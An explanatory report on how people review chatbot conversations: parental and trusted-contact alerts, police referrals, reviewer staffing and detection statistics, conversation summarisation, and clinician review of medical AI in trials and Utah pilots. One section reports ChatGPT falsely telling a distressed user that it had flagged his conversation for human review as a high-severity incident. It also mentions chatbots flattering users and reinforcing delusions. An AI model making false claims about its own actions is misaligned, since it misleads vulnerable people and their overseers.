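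The British and Irish parents received an alert within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm. The American and Canadian parents received no alerts, though the researchers kept checking for at least five days after the test. None of the parents received an alert about eating disorders.

Four cases is a very small sample. If alerts reach a fixed share of parents in such cases, a result of two out of four means that share could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The test does show that the same questions don't reliably produce the same alert. It can't show why, because nobody outside OpenAI can see whether the software missed the American and Canadian conversations or a reviewer decided against an alert.

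A larger test also found that alerts were rare. In Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but received no alerts. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts.

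The Institute suggests that alerts depend on an account's history and not on how serious a message is. The British and Irish results suggest this isn't the full explanation, since those accounts were new and produced alerts within minutes. History may still make an alert more likely. A system could reasonably look for a pattern that develops over weeks, but a parent who has just linked an account would probably not expect to wait for such a pattern to emerge.

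Some coverage instead understated the alerts. The summary of Chatterjee's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) says that ChatGPT "doesn't alert parents" when teenagers talk about self-harm and suicide. It sometimes does, so a parent who has received no alert can't tell whether there was no such conversation or the system missed one.

These alerts respond to signs that a teenager may be in danger, not to harmful answers from the chatbot, so a calm question followed by dangerous advice may alert nobody. The Center's researchers judged 49 of ChatGPT's 120 first answers harmful. They then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the other 71 questions, often claiming that the request was for homework or fiction, and by the end had a harmful answer in 98 of the 120 cases. Because they were so persistent, the final figure is a poor estimate of what an ordinary teenager would see.

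A chatbot can also send the user directly to a person by suggesting a crisis line. This needs no linked account, reviewer or queue on the provider's side. In the Institute's tests after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, ChatGPT did not suggest a crisis line in more than a quarter of the cases in which the testers thought it should have.

### An escalation that never happened

A chatbot can also claim to have contacted someone when it hasn't. For *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025), who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read and analyzed more than a million words of Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT from May 2025. ChatGPT had spent nearly a month persuading Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands.

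When Brooks realized what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks was suspicious and asked whether this was true. ChatGPT said his distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. A few hours later he asked for an update, and it told him the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

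ChatGPT had made this up. It couldn't send a conversation to a human reviewer or check whether OpenAI's automated systems had flagged anything. OpenAI confirmed both points to Adler.

Brooks doubted the claim, questioned it and asked again later, as a careful user should, but every answer came from the chatbot he was trying to check. He couldn't see OpenAI's internal systems, and he couldn't infer anything from the lack of a reply, since he probably wouldn't have heard back in the first few hours of a real review either. He also had no equivalent of the embassy website that the woman in the passport case could have checked.

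A false promise of review can also do more harm than an ordinary error, because a user who believes that a safety team is reading his conversation may stop looking for help and wait for the team to act. Adler mentions another user in distress who believed that ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which actually could have passed on his report. After an automated message, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT used for him and managing what it remembered. He replied that this was a serious report of psychological harm and asked for someone in safety or legal affairs. The next reply gave a general explanation of hallucination and advised him to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried a third time, attaching files of excerpts, but his report apparently never reached anyone with the authority to act on it.

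Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its own features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. Preventing errors about features should be easier than preventing errors about drugs or law, because the provider knows the right answer. The case involved a model from early 2025, so it doesn't show how often current chatbots make such promises.

Training a chatbot to be honest may not be enough for a user who has to decide whether to believe a particular message. Now that ChatGPT sometimes gives real notice of a human review, a false notice could sound more plausible than it did to Brooks. A provider could solve this by confirming every real escalation somewhere the model can't write to, such as in an email from the company or on a case page in the user's account. The user could then check the claim without knowing how the system works.

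### What the law requires in a crisis

Sundaram reports that the state laws on chatbots mostly require companies to disclose that the user isn't talking to a person and to address safety, particularly for children. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which are designed to hold human-like conversations that can meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service such as a hotline. The law doesn't require staff to read or join the conversation.

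From July 2027, operators in California will also have to report each year how many such referrals they made. Like the counts in New York City's proposal, these figures won't measure how many people called a hotline rather than closing the window.

China's internet regulator proposed a stronger duty in its December 2025 draft rules for human-like AI services. If a user explicitly threatened suicide, the draft called for a person to take over the conversation and for the provider to contact a guardian or emergency contact. Trusted Contact falls between the two approaches. It involves a human reviewer and someone close to the user, but the user keeps talking to the chatbot. A takeover could stop the chatbot from making things worse, though it would require trained staff at every hour and in every language the chatbot supports.

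### Privacy, silence and false alarms

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell their families, and escalation reveals some of that to strangers or relatives. Brinsa accepts that teenagers need room to ask embarrassing questions in private. To limit this exposure, OpenAI makes Trusted Contact optional and leaves the details out of the alert. This protects the user's privacy from the contact, but reviewers still have to look at the situation to judge it. The contact also knows very little when making the call. This seems a fair compromise for an adult who chose the contact, but the case is harder for a teenager who fears the parent on the linked account.

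Users who know that an alert is possible might also stop confiding in the chatbot. Suppose 100 people at risk would have told it how they felt, and ten of them would have got help because it suggested calling a hotline. If alerts doubled that rate but half of the people kept quiet, ten would still get help, but the 50 who kept quiet would no longer have the chatbot to confide in. None of the tests of parental alerts measured this effect, because the testers were only pretending to be teenagers. Keeping the alerts secret might avoid it, but people would have good reason to feel betrayed when they found out.

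False alarms are unavoidable if the threshold is low enough to catch most emergencies, and they can do serious harm when the response is a visit from the police. A mistaken call from a worried friend is much easier to put right. OpenAI admits that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", and relies on its reviewers to stop the clearest mistakes. The reviewers can't help when the software misses an emergency and never sends them the conversation.

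Reviewers' workload matters too. A reviewer with too many cases will take longer or read less carefully, and OpenAI has given a target of under an hour but no record of how often it meets it. Under New York City's proposal, customers waiting for an airline would see an estimated wait. A person in crisis who has been told that someone may be notified doesn't know how long the review will take, and shouldn't put off calling for help.

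## What do people who read conversations afterwards catch?

Besides the reviewers who decide on alerts to parents and trusted contacts, other staff read chatbot conversations afterwards to look for users who are planning violence or fraud. Contractors rate answers to improve the next model, and researchers study how a chatbot behaves across many conversations.

| Kind of reading | Who reads | What they see | What can follow | What the user hears |
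|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety review | Trained staff and investigators | Conversations that software or another person has flagged | A warning, a ban, an alert to a relative, a report to the police | News of a warning or ban, but not of a wrong answer |
| Quality rating | Contractors | Ordinary conversations, without usernames | Changes to later models | Nothing |
| Sampling and aggregate analysis | Researchers, with the help of software | A random sample, or summaries of very many conversations | Statistics, and changes to models or rules | Nothing |

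The last column follows OpenAI's published procedures, which don't include telling users that an answer was wrong. If a contractor noticed the passport mistake, a later model might learn the right rule, but the airline would still stop the woman at the gate.

### From a flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) sets out how the company handles possible violence:

1. Automated tools scan what users write and how they behave for signs of a violation or of danger.
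2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behavior over time. The reviewer can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on.
3. If the violation calls for a ban, OpenAI aims to close the account immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to block new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Cases that suggest serious harm in the real world go to a more detailed investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones.
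5. If the conversations point to "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

A human reader is most useful at the second step. A crime novelist, a student frightened by the news and a man planning an attack may all ask about the same rifle, and the rest of the conversation often shows which of them is asking. Some users reveal their plans only over several messages that each look harmless.

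OpenAI also has a team of analysts, investigators and security engineers who look for organized misuse. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes one of their cases, in which a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert operations. OpenAI concluded that the wider effort was large and sustained.

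In cases like this, the evidence is in the user's messages. A reviewer checking the passport conversation for signs of violence or fraud would close it within seconds.

What reviewers find also depends on what their company asks them to look for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* article reprinted by Khaleej Times, reports that OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems such as fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation. They weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so the company didn't see how many disturbing conversations there were.

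Even a correct flag has no effect until someone acts on it. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm without intervening, according to Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*. OpenAI argues that the complaint quoted his chats selectively. At the time, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* described human review for users who planned to harm others. The company wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, citing privacy.

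### A hundred false alarms for every real one

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations and one in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 1,000 dangerous conversations. A detector flags 95% of those and only 1% of the harmless ones. This is a very good detector. Its d′ is about 4, while people looking for contradictions in a model's reasoning managed about 1.5. Still, 1% of almost 10 million is a large number:

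- **True flags:** 0.95 × 1,000 = 950
- **False flags:** 0.01 × 9,999,000 = 99,990

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. The company can raise the detector's threshold for flagging, but it will then miss more dangerous conversations. The next table keeps d′ the same and assumes that a reviewer needs five minutes to read a flagged conversation in context.

| Harmless conversations flagged | Dangerous conversations flagged (of 1,000) | False flags | Flags that are right | Eight-hour shifts needed |
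|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 99,990 | 0.9% | 1,051 |
| 0.1% | 811 | 9,999 | 7.5% | 113 |
| 0.01% | 600 | 1,000 | 37.5% | 17 |

A company with a small team will be tempted to choose the last row, even though 400 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations would never reach a person. A second automated check could make this choice easier. If it were as good as the first detector and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, about 900 true flags and 1,000 false ones would remain. But both programs may well wrongly flag the same conversation about a crime novel, so the real improvement would be smaller.

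The OpenAI team that reads ChatGPT conversations seems to have been understaffed. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that can't keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages.

Such a team could easily fall behind. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) puts this at more than 1.35 million people a week, assuming 900 million users. Spending five minutes on each person would take 112,500 hours a week, the work of about 2,800 full-time reviewers, even if the detector never raised a false alarm.

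### Tumbler Ridge and the threshold for calling the police

More reviewers can't help if the company reads a dangerous conversation and decides not to report it. Victims of the February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege in lawsuits that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning an attack and decided, after a "contentious internal debate", not to warn the authorities (Mother Jones, 2026).

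If there was such a debate, the software and the first reader had already flagged the case. The decision then depended on how likely an attack had to seem before OpenAI would call the police.

If failing to report a real attacker is 1,000 times as bad as sending the police to someone harmless, then by the same reasoning as for hedged answers, the company should report anyone whose chance of carrying out an attack is above about 0.1%. Among people at that threshold, it would report 999 harmless people for every attacker. An "imminent and credible" risk presumably means a much higher probability, so a company that uses this standard is treating a missed attack as far less than 1,000 times as bad as a false report.

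False reports can do serious harm. Sending armed officers to a person's home can get someone killed, and a person who was only venting may never trust a chatbot or a counselor again. It's also much easier to recognize the important conversation after an attack than before it, when reviewers see many people who write about violence in similar terms and never act.

OpenAI's policy on reporting users to the police has become firmer. In August 2025, the company wrote that it "may refer" a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. By April 2026, it wrote that "we notify law enforcement" when there is an imminent and credible risk, and that a user need not have named a target, a weapon or a time. But the policy still uses the word "imminent", which fits badly when someone writes about an attack months in advance. The new wording also doesn't show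 how much the staff's decisions have changed.

A ban, which falls between doing nothing and calling the police, stops the user from getting more help from that chatbot, but the company also loses sight of what he is planning. He may go to a competitor. The same problem applies to a feature OpenAI announced in October 2026. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times. Software can do this within seconds, but someone still has to decide whether the user is dangerous.

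Sometimes a company looks for an attacker's conversations only after the attack. OpenAI learned of the shooting at Florida State University in late April 2025, identified an account that it believed belonged to the suspect, and gave the information to the police. This may have helped the investigation, but it could not prevent the shooting.

### What 200 referrals can tell us

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter. OpenAI also didn't say which countries the referrals went to, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, or how many led to an arrest.

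At 3 billion messages a day, 200 referrals a quarter is about one for every 1.4 billion messages. Nobody can tell whether that is too few without knowing how many users were planning violence.

OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil, accused of spending two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He must have been arrested around June 20, so this referral came before the quarter OpenAI was reporting on.

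The man's lawyer denies that his client is guilty and complains that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, investigators couldn't see whether the chatbot had discouraged him, played along as if he were writing fiction, or given him ideas. Reviewers need to read both sides of a conversation to know what a chatbot did wrong.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. The company hasn't committed to publishing particular figures. The most useful figures would be the number of flags staff read, the share they dismissed, the share of referrals the police found justified, and the number of attackers whose conversations OpenAI had seen but not reported. A count of referrals alone would rise whether the company got better at finding dangerous users or became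 more willing to report harmless ones.

### Contractors who rate ordinary conversations

Far more people may read conversations to improve the chatbot than to look for danger. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation. The contractors rate and criticize ChatGPT's replies. According to internal documents, they are training it to flatter users less and to avoid presenting itself as human. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

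These readers see conversations that nobody flagged, so unlike the safety reviewers, they could come across the passport answer, but they might not notice the mistake. A contractor can recognize flattery just by reading, but has to look up a country's entry rules. A contractor without medical training can judge a drug answer no better than the participants in the HealthTap experiment, who doubted only 13% of the weaker AI answers. The contractors' approval could then reward convincing mistakes, as sometimes happens in RLHF.

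Some raters may be using AI to judge answers. Contractors on OpenAI projects lost their jobs or were taken off projects for using AI tools despite explicit bans, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Contractors Hired To Humanise ChatGPT Were Caught Using AI* (2026), which summarizes another 404 Media investigation. A rater who asks a chatbot whether an answer is correct has the same problem as a user who does.

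People with relevant training can do more. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts to change how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. Responses that fell short of the behavior OpenAI wanted became 65% to 80% less common. OpenAI chose the standard and measured the results itself, but an outside test also found large differences between its older and newer models.

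In that test, described in Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), the doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls simulated a conversation in which a vulnerable user became more and more delusional. GPT-4o consistently supported the delusions, while the newer GPT-5.2 was consistently safe and became safer as the conversation went on. The models differ in many ways, so the test can't show how much of the improvement came from the experts' work. But it does show that developers can fix a serious fault in a chatbot's behavior, which protects far more people than correcting one conversation at a time.

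### How many conversations make a good sample?

Neither flags nor ratings tell a company how often its chatbot makes a particular mistake. A random sample can, and it doesn't have to be enormous. If a fault occurs in a share *p* of conversations, the chance that *n* randomly chosen ones contain no example is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For *p* = 1 in 10,000, this chance falls below 5% when *n* reaches 29,956. So if experts read about 30,000 random conversations and never find the fault, the company can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. If each conversation takes five minutes to read, ten reviewers could do this in a little over six weeks.

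The calculation assumes that the reader recognizes the fault every time. A reader who catches only half of the examples would need about 60,000 clean conversations for the same confidence, and one who catches 13%, like the HealthTap participants, would need about 230,000. Even a reader who catches every example would need about 47,000 conversations if one of them contained the fault. At ChatGPT's volume, a fault in just under 1 in 10,000 answers could affect almost 300,000 answers a day.

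Reviewers can find errors on a rare subject much more efficiently by reading only conversations about that subject. If one conversation in 1,000 is about combining drugs, and the chatbot gives dangerous advice in a tenth of those, the fault affects 1 in 10,000 conversations overall. A pharmacist who read 29 conversations about combining drugs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one example. She would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen conversations for the same chance.

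This kind of reading is better suited than safety review to catching factual errors, because the reader can be an expert, has time to look up the rule, and is looking for faults in the answer rather than in the user. But like any sampling, it doesn't help the other users who received the same advice.

### Summaries instead of conversations

Companies can also study millions of conversations without having anyone read them. Chatterji and colleagues did this when they used language models to sort ChatGPT messages by topic. Anthropic's Clio, a system for analyzing how people use Claude, goes further and lets the topics emerge from the conversations:

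1. A language model summarizes each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details.
2. Software groups the summaries by similarity of meaning.
3. A model writes a title and a description for each group.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few people or conversations, because a description of a very small group could identify someone.
5. Analysts explore the descriptions and the size of each group.

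Using a model to summarize and group conversations can reveal a use that nobody thought to look for, such as a sudden rise in questions about a new scam. It is much worse at finding wrong answers. Suppose 5,000 people ask how long their passports must be valid for one country, and the chatbot gives 4,000 of them an outdated rule. The summary would be something like "the user asked about passport validity, and the assistant explained the requirement", whichever rule the chatbot gave. If the model writing the summaries has learned the same outdated rule, it is unlikely to flag the error. A dozen conversations containing dangerous advice about an unusual combination of drugs might not appear at all, because the group is too small.

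A company can still use the groups to decide what to test. Once it knows that 5,000 people have asked about this country, an employee can ask the chatbot the same question and compare the answer with the embassy's website, without reading any traveler's conversation.

Software counts of rare events can also be far off if the assumed rate of false flags is slightly wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose that 0.07% is the true share and that a classifier catches 95% of these users. If the company believes that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, but the true rate is 1.1%, its estimate will be about 0.18%, more than double the true share.

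OpenAI acknowledged that such conversations are "difficult to detect and measure given how rare they are" (quoted by Stephen in *Irish Tech News*). It hasn't published its definition or its detection method. A member of a council that advises OpenAI on well-being told *The Observer* (republished by the Pulitzer Center) that council members didn't know how the company had reached the figure either. The estimate is good evidence that the problem deserves attention, but it doesn't reliably show whether the problem is growing.

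Companies also have to weigh a finding about users in general against other priorities, and nobody has to act on it the way a reviewer has to make a decision about a flagged conversation. OpenAI and MIT researchers surveyed more than 4,000 users, followed 981 people for a month, and published troubling results about heavy users in March 2025. According to the *New York Times* article reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, safety researchers then suggested encouraging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and OpenAI did not act on the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had been affected.

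### Privacy, reviewers and what users leave out

Project Lily's contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI says it tries to remove personal information first, though it admits that sensitive details can get through. Reviewers may also see summaries of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). A reviewer who knows someone's job, town and illness may still be able to identify them without a name. Users can opt out of having future conversations used this way, but that doesn't withdraw earlier ones that were already eligible.

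When a company keeps conversations for later reading, outsiders can also try to obtain them. OpenAI reports that the *New York Times*, which is suing it, first asked for 1.4 billion private ChatGPT conversations and then demanded 20 million, to look for people getting around the newspaper's paywall. Most of the users who had those conversations have nothing to do with the dispute.

The work can be hard on the people who do it. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, revealed the conditions of workers who helped make ChatGPT less toxic. In the Pulitzer Center's account of OpenAI's safety team, Sarah, a former reader, felt as if she "read people's diaries for a living".

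Better software won't necessarily make this easier. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each flag reads 96 conversations in a shift. With the loosest setting in the earlier table, about one of them is dangerous and the rest are private conversations she didn't need to see. With the strictest setting, 36 are dangerous. The company then needs far fewer reviewers and invades far fewer people's privacy, but each reviewer spends much more of the day reading dangerous conversations. A company that makes its detector stricter should therefore also shorten reviewers' shifts.

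Users who expect a stranger to read their messages may leave out information the chatbot needs, such as that they have diabetes or take a blood thinner. The effect may be small now because so few people know about the readers, but it may grow as more people find out. Someone who works with the prompts told 404 Media that users wouldn't imagine a contractor analyzing their conversations.

Privacy is a weaker objection to telling users about errors, because software could do most of the searching and messaging. If a company discovered that its chatbot had been giving out an old passport rule, it could automatically search for the affected conversations and send each user a short message saying that the answer about passport validity may have been wrong and asking them to check with the embassy. Many more false alarms would be acceptable than in a system for calling the police, because someone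 who had received the right answer would lose only a few minutes confirming it.

A message like this could reach the woman with the passport weeks before her flight, but it would help the man on warfarin only if it arrived before he took the ibuprofen.

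## Does professional review before delivery catch the errors?

If a doctor had read the chatbot's answer before the man on warfarin did, she could have replaced the ibuprofen with something safer. This kind of review is best documented in medicine, because diagnosing patients and prescribing drugs usually require a license.

### A chatbot that asks and a doctor who answers

AMIE is Google's research system for medical conversations. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, which may question patients but not advise them. It works in four steps:

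1. g-AMIE asks about symptoms, medical history and medication. A second program checks each reply for personal medical advice and rewrites any that it finds.
2. g-AMIE summarizes what it has learned and asks the patient to correct it.
3. It writes notes with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the notes next to the full transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

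The trial used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, talking once to g-AMIE, once to a doctor with a few years' experience, and once to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three had to hold back their advice. Twenty experienced doctors reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who had written them, and 19 other doctors evaluated the results.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Less experienced doctors |
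|---|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis was right | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
| Evaluators rated the overall result favorably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage because they had no training in this unusual way of working. The trial is more useful as evidence about the reviewers.

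The reviewers thought that about 40% of sections across the three groups needed a clinically significant edit, such as adding a test or sending the patient for more urgent care. But the evaluators judged that the edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only four of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13.

Reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes by cutting its reasons for a diagnosis, and an evaluator may have counted that as a loss, so this result doesn't mean the reviewers harmed 13 patients. Still, the share of drafts that reviewers change is a poor measure of how many errors they catch.

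Some errors got through review. According to automated grading, g-AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was wrong in 11 cases. The reviewers withheld only four messages, so they sent one in at least seven of those cases. Even if all four improved diagnoses were among those seven, at least three patients would have received a message based on the wrong first choice.

Reviewers were good at correcting details that g-AMIE had invented or omitted. In one case, g-AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its notes and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor can catch this omission by comparing the notes with the transcript.

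Reviewers can't tell from the transcript how a patient would have answered a question that g-AMIE never asked. The system covered 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians. No good doctor would ask about every item on such a list, but if g-AMIE hadn't asked the man with the sore knee about blood thinners, ibuprofen might have looked fine to the reviewer as well.

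Doctors spent about 40% less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than doctors in an earlier study spent on a full text consultation. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review takes 12, so a doctor can help five patients an hour instead of three.

### Checking replies within minutes

Some medical chatbots answer immediately while a clinician follows the conversation. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. Each conversation has an assigned general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. Therabot, a mental health chatbot, combines automated checks with live monitoring and can pass a conversation to a clinician within minutes.

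A patient may therefore act on a wrong reply before anyone corrects it. A correction after fifteen minutes is soon enough for most skin care advice, but not for someone wrongly told that she doesn't need an ambulance. The man on warfarin might have taken his first ibuprofen by then, though a correction would still spare him several more days of it.

This also takes more of clinicians' time, since one has to be available whenever patients are chatting. With g-AMIE, the doctor can review the case later.

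### Doctors miss the AI's errors too

A reviewer who reads a draft diagnosis may look for reasons it fits and stop once she finds some. This is one form of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested whether doctors who know about AI's weaknesses are still vulnerable to automation bias. All 44 participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received some in which the researchers had planted clinically significant mistakes.

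About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT. Those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, according to NEJM Clinician, so neither their medical knowledge nor the course fully protected them from the errors.

Both groups had ChatGPT, so the gap between them combines the harm from bad suggestions with the benefit of good ones. The trial can't show whether the doctors with flawed advice did worse than they would have done without ChatGPT. The doctors also chose whether to consult it, whereas a reviewer sees the AI's draft from the start. Seeing the draft from the start might make the bias stronger, although a reviewer also knows that her job is to look for mistakes.

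### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes treatments. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients pay a $4.99 subscription, answer health questions and upload photos of their face.

The AI can prescribe only treatments that patients apply to the skin. It must turn away or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out three stages of review:

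| Stage | Who checks | What the check could catch | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two doctors approve every prescription before it goes to a pharmacy | An unsuitable drug, or signs of a different skin disease, in time to stop the prescription | Anything the patient left out and the photos don't show |
| 2 | Doctors review prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them | The same mistakes up to a week late, and possibly early side effects | Harm in the first few days |
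| 3 | Doctors audit at least 10% of cases each month, plus every reported injury or disagreement | A mistake that the AI makes often | Most mistakes that affect only one patient |

Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical advisor, told KSL that the first stage would cover 100 patients and the second about 500 more. Before the first stage can end, the state requires the doctors to agree with the AI at least 95% of the time and the AI to miss no mandatory stops, such as a pregnancy, in "hundreds of cases", so 100 patients might not be enough.

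They would also be weak evidence of safety. By the sampling formula used earlier, 100 prescriptions without a missed stop would give 95% confidence only that the AI misses fewer than 3 in 100, and 600 would lower that limit to 1 in 200. Fadul says Nolla also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. Those tests can show whether the AI reads photos correctly, but not how often real patients forget to mention something important.

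In the third stage, the number of patients matters as much as the percentage that doctors audit. Suppose one prescription in 100 is wrong and Nolla issues 100 a month. If doctors audit 10% of them, they have a 10% chance of checking the one with that month's mistake, and a 28% chance of missing every mistake for a year. With 1,000 prescriptions a month, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first month. A small pilot therefore needs to audit a larger share of its cases.

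Late review is much easier to defend for acne treatments than for blood thinners. The wrong cream will usually do limited harm in a week, and patients have weekly check-ins and can request a free doctor's consultation at any time. If the AI causes a serious injury, Nolla must tell the state within 24 hours and go back to having doctors review every prescription.

### What 95% agreement proves

A doctor can agree with the AI because it is right or because she has missed its mistake. Automation bias therefore makes the AI look better than it is. This could lead to lighter review, which automation bias also makes less safe.

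Suppose the AI gets eight prescriptions in 100 wrong, and doctors approve all the correct ones:

| Reviewers | Mistakes they catch (of 8) | Agreement with the AI | Meets the 95% standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor who catches 90% | 7.2 | 92.8% | No |
| One doctor who catches 50% | 4 | 96% | Yes |
| Two doctors who each catch 50%, with unrelated misses | 6 | 94% | No |
| Two doctors who each catch the same 50% | 4 | 96% | Yes |

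Utah's requirement for two independent doctors is a good precaution, but both may miss a mistake if they rely on the same photos and patient answers. Their agreement would be better evidence if each doctor wrote down a diagnosis and treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

The AI could also reach 95% agreement by chance. If doctors agreed with it only 90% of the time in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, and well below a 1% chance over 300.

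### Five months of prescription refills

Such figures can be hard to interpret, as an older pilot in Utah shows. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions that a doctor originally wrote. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that a doctor must reconsider the dose, side effects and possible interactions at every refill.

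Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months, when doctors working for Doctronic reviewed every case. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 720 and passed the other 280 to a doctor. The reviewers agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, or about 655, and wanted more information about the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65, and in 97% of the 720 cases at least one doctor supported the renewal.

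The AI would fail Nolla's 95% standard on the first figure and pass on the second. But the second doctor looked only at the cases the first had questioned, so a dangerous interaction that both the AI and the first doctor missed would be in one of the 655 cases that didn't get a second opinion.

The 91% might also make the AI look worse than it is. According to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, the reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Some disagreements may therefore have come from doctors' different habits. The state has started an independent evaluation, which could help settle this if its doctors also examine renewals that the first reviewer approved.

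Doctors judged 31% of the AI's escalations overly cautious. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals as a result. Doctronic also needs to know which dangerous renewals its reviewers wrongly approved, but those are much harder to find. If the company learns mainly from unnecessary escalations, the AI could become less cautious without becoming more accurate.

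According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months. This evidence is reassuring but limited, because a doctor was still approving every refill and patients may not connect a later problem with the prescription.

The state has since improved its test for moving to lighter review. Originally, Doctronic needed 250 filled prescriptions in total, which could have meant barely more than one for each of the 191 drugs on its list. The company now needs 250 for each group of medications, which makes it harder for a good record on common, low-risk drugs to hide problems with others.

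### When a reviewer gives false assurance

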